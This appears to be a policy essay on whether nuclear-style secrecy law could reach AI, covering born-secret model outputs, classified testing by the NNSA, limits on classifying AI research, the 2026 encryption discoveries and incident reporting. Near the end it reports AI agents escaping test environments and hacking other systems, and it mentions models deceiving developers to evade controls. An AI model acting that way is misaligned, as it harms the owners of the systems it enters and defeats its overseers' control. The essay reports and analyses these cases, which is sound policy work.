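Other reviewers were meanwhile hiding facts that had never been secret. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, found that the Pentagon had blacked out how many long-range missiles the United States had in 1971, from charts that the Secretary of Defense had published that year. The Pentagon restored the figures on appeal in September 2006. The government had deliberately published them in 1971 because it wanted Moscow to know how strong the United States was.

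The department had a better case for withdrawing designs. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007) listed 1,193 more pages, 339 of which contained Restricted Data, some of it on early weapons. The department argued, as the National Research Council had, that simple designs would be the easiest for a new nuclear state to use. Historians had objected in History News Network's *NCH Washington Update* (2006) that nobody had documented a terrorist plot based on American archives. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government seeking a bomb would be unlikely to reveal which files it had read.

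The page-by-page rule is still in force. In December 2025, Congress added a similar rule for the department's own documents in the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025).

### Which secrets were worth keeping?

The best candidates for secrecy are details of how to produce fissile material. Reprocessing chemistry in the 1950s and centrifuge designs in the 1960s could each have spared a new programme years of trial and error. These details became less valuable as ordinary industry improved, but they were still valuable when officials had to decide whether to keep them secret. Detailed weapon designs also deserve protection, even obsolete ones. Stockpile totals needed protection only while the arsenal was tiny, and information about health hazards seldom needed it.

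Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that access to written information has seldom decided whether a country got the bomb. He thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it delays countries trying to build one, which is reasonable but hard to prove. He said officials keep so many unimportant facts secret because releasing any one of them brings a modest benefit and a small chance of disaster, and can't be undone, so waiting always looks sensible. Thousands of such decisions produce a mass of secrets that discourages people from discussing nuclear policy at all, and reviewers don't see that harm when they decide about a single page.

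## Does nuclear secrecy law reach AI, and could AI research be classified in the same way?

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for information that a computer produces, so an AI chatbot's answer about bomb design could be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on a user's screen. The Act does not cover research on AI itself, because methods for training a model are not data on nuclear weapons, fissile material or nuclear energy. The government would need another legal authority to make that research secret, as it once did with much of nuclear physics.

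### Can a chatbot's answer be born secret?

Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a chatbot's answer could be secret even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government argued that a writer could create a secret by combining public facts. A chatbot combines facts from an enormous number of documents, so the company supplying it might disclose Restricted Data without ever having seen any.

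Zhang and Henderson distinguish between two ways of releasing a model. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can filter what users see, and perhaps only the answers would be secret. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards fairly easily. They suggest that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights may have been born secret during training.

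The argument that the Atomic Energy Act covers a model's answers follows from the Act's definition of Restricted Data, though no appeals court has decided whether that definition is constitutional. The argument that the Act covers a model's weights is less certain, because a model may produce several contradictory designs, and a user without a clearance cannot tell which is right. If officials objected to one of the designs, they would confirm that it was right, as they did with Howard Morland's article.

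Producing Restricted Data is also not a crime in itself. The main offence requires someone to pass it on, and to intend or have reason to expect injury to the United States or advantage to a foreign nation. A company that sells a chatbot for homework and programming has no such intent, so a prosecutor would have to show that it had reason to expect such a result. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings might help to prove this. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the weapons and hacking risks it had predicted a year earlier. They also point out that once Judge Warren had decided the article in *The Progressive* was dangerous, he seemed to assume the magazine had reason to believe it would cause injury.

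But a general warning about future models is poor evidence that a company expected particular data to reach a particular kind of user. Warren was deciding whether to halt an article after officials had told the editors it was secret. In a criminal trial, the government would have to prove the company's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The government's case would be much stronger if official testers had told a company that its model gave out real weapons information and the company had published the weights anyway. The Act also lets the government seek an injunction before a release, which matters more for weights because nobody can recall them.

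Treating warnings as evidence of guilt would give companies a reason to stop testing their models or to keep quiet about the results. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance instead. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

Zhang and Henderson's reading of the Act could also limit the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for mass deaths from weapons their models helped create. The governor vetoed the bill, but Zhang and Henderson think federal law might have overridden its nuclear provisions anyway.

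### Testing for secrets that developers cannot see

A developer has to recognise nuclear secrets to stop a model from giving them out, but its staff cannot lawfully see them without clearances. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its safety report on the model o1. It had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, so it could not properly assess some steps in making a nuclear weapon. It believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a full evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement.

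The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) employs people who can judge whether an AI model's answers contain sensitive nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

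Anthropic explained in 2025 that, after a year of tests, the NNSA gave it a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency could not simply give the company its secrets to block, so it wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. To protect users' privacy, the company tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the labels.

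The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that only about a quarter of the roughly 300 test prompts, or around 80, were harmless. That is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3 percent. Real users seldom ask about building nuclear weapons, so even a lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones. After Anthropic put the classifier into use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, but a second program that reviewed flagged conversations in groups correctly identified them as harmless.

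This arrangement let a company screen for secrets without learning them, but outsiders cannot check the list or the NNSA's judgements. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers. Zhang and Henderson argue that private talks with the government might work for a handful of large companies, but that smaller ones need a clear process. A filter on a company's own computers also has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone else is running.

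Nuclear knowledge may not be the most important thing to test AI models for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of expert workshops held by an association of AI companies, concluded that the main obstacle for a malicious group is getting nuclear material. It suggested focusing on the security of nuclear sites, partly because AI could piece together public information about their weak points. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, says the company concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because they have the lowest barriers to entry.

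The Nth Country Experiment, in which physicists designed a credible bomb from open literature, supports that priority. An AI model could make more difference to a government that already had uranium and factories but lacked the practical knowledge to use them. The Soviet project found that kind of knowledge much harder to steal than a design.

### What did officials tell Marc Andreessen?

In December 2024 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had supported Donald Trump's campaign, described meetings with Biden administration officials that May. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he recalled telling them that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, they answered that the government had taken entire branches of physics out of open research during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics behind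 AI if it decided it had to.

His business partner, Ben Horowitz, remembers a milder answer. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he says he complained that regulating models meant outlawing mathematics. An official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed that the government had the power but did not announce a plan to use it. Horowitz and his partner both invest in AI start-ups and opposed the administration's approach.

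TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) cautioned that it was unclear how others remembered the meetings, and that the administration's public policy was milder. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description (TechCrunch, *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's description "True" in March 2026, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks had not worked in the Biden administration, so his support adds little to the evidence.

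The most direct reply came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast of March 2025. Buchanan had met Andreessen once. The interviewer asked him about another of Andreessen's claims, that officials wanted only two or three large companies to develop AI, and Buchanan answered that the administration had favoured competition. The interviewer did not ask about classifying mathematics, but Buchanan mentioned a government report of July 2024 that found no evidence yet for restricting models with published weights. That report appeared two months after the meetings and is hard to reconcile with a plan to make the underlying mathematics secret.

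The historical comparison was partly right. The government kept whole subjects out of open research for a time, including controlled fusion until 1958, but it released much basic physics soon after the war. Horowitz wonders whether classified discoveries might explain slow progress in fundamental physics since then, but he admits he does not know what the government classified.

### Would the courts allow it?

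Some researchers concerned about AI risk have discussed secrecy more openly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how developers and governments could protect "algorithmic secrets", though they would prefer an international halt to advanced AI development. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme closer to the Atomic Energy Act, under which government agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including private research, and researchers could publish it only after declassification. Mark and Scher consider this policy sound but expect courts to make it difficult.

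Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a law that required a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal court ruled that the program was a form of speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare training algorithms to source code because engineers discuss them, and weights to object code because people don't discuss the trillions of numbers individually. The case is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If Mark and Scher are right, a scheme to classify research would restrict the part of AI development that has the strongest constitutional protection.

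An order not to publish AI research would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the strict standard of harm from the Pentagon Papers case. People already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do when the *Progressive* case was heard, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. A judge might therefore dismiss the danger as speculative. Judge Warren's emphasis in the *Progressive* case on the severity of the harm could help the government, but other judges don't have to follow his opinion. Bringing a case could also reveal more of the secret.

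Courts would probably be more willing to accept a law requiring a licence to release a powerful model. Such a law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. The nuclear system has no deadlines and no right of appeal, so it would be a bad template. Courts would still give national security a lot of weight. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for groups it had listed as terrorist, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

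Mark and Scher conclude that either scheme would need a new law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. They also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. The president's ordinary power to classify is too narrow, because the 2009 executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has others produce for it. A president could use it to classify AI research at a weapons laboratory, but not a private company's independent work. Congress did not face this problem in 1946, when there was no established private nuclear industry.

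### What can the government do already?

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep patent applications secret, as it did during the Second World War. The Act gives it little control over AI research, because a company can keep an algorithm as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

Export controls cover unpatented technology too, and can apply when a company shares it with a foreign employee inside the United States. But they generally exempt published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled some model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for exempting any model whose weights were public. A company could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its weights. Restricted Data has no such exemption, and remains unlawful to share even after it is published. The Trump administration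 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule on model weights.

Courts have accepted some export controls on software. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. The engineer argued that code was speech, but the judge let the charges stand.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their release. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that such orders may not work once a model's weights are known, and noted that there were still no overarching federal rules. The White House has since completed, but not published, a voluntary framework for reviewing models that apparently excludes those with open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

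Contracts can impose much stricter secrecy, but only if a company agrees. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for OpenAI engineers with security clearances to help the department use the company's models, and for safety researchers with clearances to take part. People with clearances accept limits on what they can publish about classified work. If the government hired enough leading AI researchers on such terms, it could keep a large part of the field secret without a new law.

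## Which of these costs would heavy secrecy around AI repeat?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest public case for locking down AI laboratories. He argued that American companies were building what could become the country's most powerful weapon with no better security than an ordinary start-up. Thousands of employees had access to the most important research, with almost no background checks. He expected China to steal what it needed once its leaders understood how much AI mattered.

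Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of a model's weights, which are the finished product, but he worried even more about the theft of the methods companies use to train better models. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, stolen methods that let a rival use a tenth of the computing would be equivalent to two years of progress. He thought American controls on chip exports perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, so leaked methods could easily cancel out the controls' effect.

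His remedies resemble those of the Manhattan Project: vetted staff in secure rooms, constant monitoring, strict compartments and data centres cut off from outside networks. He thought only the government could provide this much security. He believed the secrets could be kept, since perhaps a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms already guard secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. In his view, secrecy couldச preserve a lead of a year or two, which would leave enough time to make very powerful AI safe, instead of a month or two, which would not.

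Aschenbrenner conceded that security would slow research, but he preferred moving at 90 percent of full speed with a lead to having no lead. That trade is good only if rivals depend on theft. If a lockdown stopped every leak but slowed American progress by a tenth, a rival that could manage half the original American pace alone would quickly fall behind, but one that could manage 95 percent of it would still catch up. His main historical example, the graphite measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940, is also weaker than he assumed, because Germany probably could not have made pure enough graphite anyway.

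### How AI differs from the bomb

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are now everywhere in the debate about AI, and she thinks they are leading policy astray. She finds them useful as a warning about how much power a few individuals hold. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A president who launches a missile kills people directly, while the head of an AI company releases a product that other people may later use to do harm.

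Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful because of such differences, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The differences that matter most for secrecy are these:

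| | Atomic bomb, 1940s | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium and the plants to process it | Advanced chips |
| Rivals' delay | Four years, with help from spies | About 90 days, by some estimates |
| What a thief gets | A design, with the factories still to build | A model that runs on any suitable computers |
| Owner | The government | Private companies |
| Users | Armed forces | More than a billion people |

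Several of the proposals Hatz reviewed treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, but better training methods reduce the number of chips a model needs, while an atomic bomb always requires uranium or plutonium. If Aschenbrenner's rate held, training an equally capable model four years later would take only a hundredth as much computing. This supports his case for guarding the methods, because they could help a rival get around a shortage of chips, much as the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviet Union get around its shortage of good uranium. But a chip shortage will also hold rivals back less as they find better methods themselves.

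The short delay counts against keeping ideas secret. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concluded that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, leaving rivals close behind. The 90-day estimate comes from an anonymous source quoted by Reuters. It would support a lockdown only if Chinese companies had caught up by theft rather than by reading published work or doing their own research, and it does not show which they did.

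The Soviet Union had the plutonium design in 1945 but didn't test a bomb until four years later. A government that stole an AI model's weights could use them within days if it had enough chips. Protecting weights from theft is therefore more urgent than protecting bomb designs was, but it doesn't require classifying research. A company can secure its weights and still publish its safety tests.

### What the delay over encryption protected

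The nearest thing to a trial of heavy secrecy in AI concerns encryption, which keeps messages, payments and state secrets private by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public.

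According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government had known for months and had been talking privately with the companies since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. As far as anyone has reported, the companies, like the physicists who censored themselves in 1940, were complying with a request and not a secrecy law.

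Frontier AI companies privately warned the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, about weaknesses in existing encryption. On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say these methods do not share the weaknesses. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk.

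Hiding the method of attack protects everyone who still uses the weak algorithms, but most of them did not know until December that they needed to hurry. Google and the Mozilla software community sped up their plans only after the announcement, and Mozilla, at least, could presumably have started sooner. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so the longer a system keeps using the weak algorithms, the more of its data they may eventually read.

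Officials could have told people to hurry without explaining the attack, which is roughly what they did in December. The presidential committee on radiation experiments drew the same distinction about the Green Run. But rivals would have learned from an earlier warning about encryption that there was a weakness to find. The NSA's guidance may also have narrowed their search. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

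A few months of silence is therefore defensible if officials spent them preparing for the change. Outsiders cannot judge whether they did, and the companies have refused to publish exactly when they made the discoveries. The secrecy also has to last a long time to do much good. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027, and in March Google recommended 2029 as the deadline for everyone. If foreign laboratories are only months behind, they may find the same weaknesses long before most systems are safe, and an early warning would then do more good than prolonged secrecy.

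### Who could check the findings?

Anthropic had handled two other discoveries more openly that year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their method from the American government's standards process.

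In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a possible attack on two of the post-quantum standards, and published the work on the 30th. An independent group of cryptographers reported that the attack would need more computing than known attacks, so the standards remained sound.

Outsiders have no such access to the findings that prompted the NSA's warning. The best independent confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). It is also reassuring that two competing companies found weaknesses separately. But the British centre is another government's security agency, and neither check shows the owner of a hospital network which systems to fix first.

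In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) complained that the civilian agency responsible for encryption standards had named no algorithms and that most academic cryptographers had kept quiet. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to information if they spoke.

Rumours spread on social media for two weeks before Anthropic published its November papers, and some people falsely claimed that RSA, a widely used encryption method, was broken (Martin 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Conflicting warnings then unsettled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*), and the price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply.

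In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames impatient commentators for the November rumours and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is a good defence of a short delay that ends in publication, as in November, but a weaker one of withholding findings with no release date. Because the published attacks were the less dangerous ones, their release does not show that the companies could safely publish the rest, but it does show how quickly outside experts can tell a serious problem from a minor one when they can read the work.

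### Researchers kept from their own work

The NSA may make the arrangement stricter. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and, for itself, a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request.

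One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. The pause applied to only one kind of mathematics, so it did not shorten the overall American lead in AI models by that much. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead if China really is 90 days behind. The people who provided these figures may have wanted the pause to end.

The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The Atomic Energy Act creates the same problem for private authors without clearances. AI companies employ many foreign experts. The Manhattan Project also depended on foreigners, but it could clear refugee physicists individually, and the war gave them a reason to accept the rules. A company today would have to seek exemptions or move the work to American staff, while foreign competitors could hire the people it excluded.

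*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about publishing attacks on systems in use but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser is a prize-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused some of this research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

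The separate discoveries support Soghoian's view that such findings are hard to monopolise, though both came from American companies with some of the most advanced models. Unlike a publication delay, a pause would also stop American researchers from looking for the next weakness. Defenders would then not learn about it from them, and a foreign government that found it would have no reason to tell them.

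Compartments inside companies could also cause accidents. Under Aschenbrenner's scheme, the people who check a model for dangerous behaviour might know little about how their colleagues trained it. A similar division caused the danger at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. There is no documented AI accident of this kind. A company could avoid the problem by giving its safety staff wide access, but that would weaken the compartments, as Oppenheimer's weekly colloquium did at Los Alamos.

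### Tests the public cannot read

In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing AI models, which it has not published. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has gone to court over the matter.

The government's reviews seem to have had consequences. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the cooperation over encryption. He could not find out why officials keep the reviews secret.

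Officials have good reason to keep some of the testing material secret. A company that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass, and a list of the dangerous answers officials look for might help someone who wanted to produce them. But publishing the general rules (who runs the tests, what kinds of danger they cover, how long they take and how a company can appeal) would give a hostile government very little. If those rules are secret, Congress and the public cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because its maker had displeased them.

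Congress at least oversaw nuclear work through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but the AI framework rests on an executive order and companies' consent. If the administration argues in court that national security requires the secrecy, judges will probably defer to it, as they usually have when agencies withheld classified records.

### When AI agents escape

Officials hid the Green Run from the people downwind for 36 years. AI companies have so far been quicker to admit at least some accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

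As with a radiation release, the people affected by an accident like this may not notice it. Someone whose computers an agent has entered needs to be told so that they can change passwords, look for damage and warn customers. If the test were classified, the company might be allowed to tell only officials with clearances, who would then decide whether to inform the victim. The AEC's record suggests that these officials might worry about lawsuits and bad publicity as well as security.

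California and the European Union now require companies to report some AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore not count.

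The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious damage to property. But the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the escaped agents. The Commission's investigations could settle the question.

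Neither law guarantees that the public will learn what happened. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Confidential reports still help, because a regulator can see a pattern across companies and order changes. But they would not have helped the families near Hanford, who needed a direct warning. Neither reporting duty requires anyone to warn the people an agent has harmed.

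### Who both promotes and assesses AI?

No American agency has all the powers over AI that the AEC had over nuclear technology, but several have conflicting jobs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department responsible for growing the country's technology industry. The US Energy Department tests models for nuclear secrets while its head, Chris Wright, promotes the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

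These conflicts were less serious when the tests were only advisory. They matter more if a bad result can stop a release, because the same officials then face pressure from companies that want approval and from leaders who want to stay ahead of China. The AEC withheld its reactor accident estimates in 1965 under similar pressure. There is no public evidence that an AI testing body has withheld a result for that reason, but so few results are published that there would probably be none even if one had.

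The NSA has a different conflict. An unfixed weakness in encryption helps it read foreign messages, but Americans are safer if everyone fixes it. The agency chose to warn people in December, and even Soghoian, who says many cryptographers see the NSA as a malicious actor, called it the most useful source of technical information that week. But if the NSA had a right to see new findings first, it could decide in private every time whether to warn people. Jay Clayton, who oversees the agency as Director of National Intelligence, also leads the president's AI task force and has described cooperation with the companies as essential to both "commercial leadership" and national security.

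The companies have the most direct conflict of interest, because they test products they want to sell. In the encryption case they reported a problem that was embarrassing for the whole industry, and by their own account they did so promptly. But each company also stood to gain from being seen to have a model that could find the problem.

### Where the parallel fails

AI laboratories would stay closed even without official secrecy. Fission research was public until 1940, but according to Aschenbrenner, the leading AI companies had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, mostly to protect them from competitors. Some costs of nuclear secrecy, such as repeated work and fewer outside critics, therefore already exist in AI, and new secrecy rules could be responsible only for making them worse. Official secrecy would add punishment for disclosure and control over findings that companies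 now choose to release.

The comparison with radiation also fails for encryption, because a warning about weak encryption reaches attackers as well as defenders. Officials deciding what to say about it face a dilemma that the AEC seldom faced when it reassured people about fallout. Telling parents near Hanford to avoid local milk would have given the Soviet Union almost nothing, so most of the secrecy about health hazards was easy to criticise.

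Outsiders can also examine AI more easily than they could a weapons plant. Anyone can test a released model, and researchers often find faults that its maker missed, as Edward Martell did when he tested the soil outside Rocky Flats. They cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. The encryption weaknesses came from unreleased models, as did the decisions VandeHei describes. For information about such models, the public depends on the companies and the government almost as completely as it once depended on the AEC.
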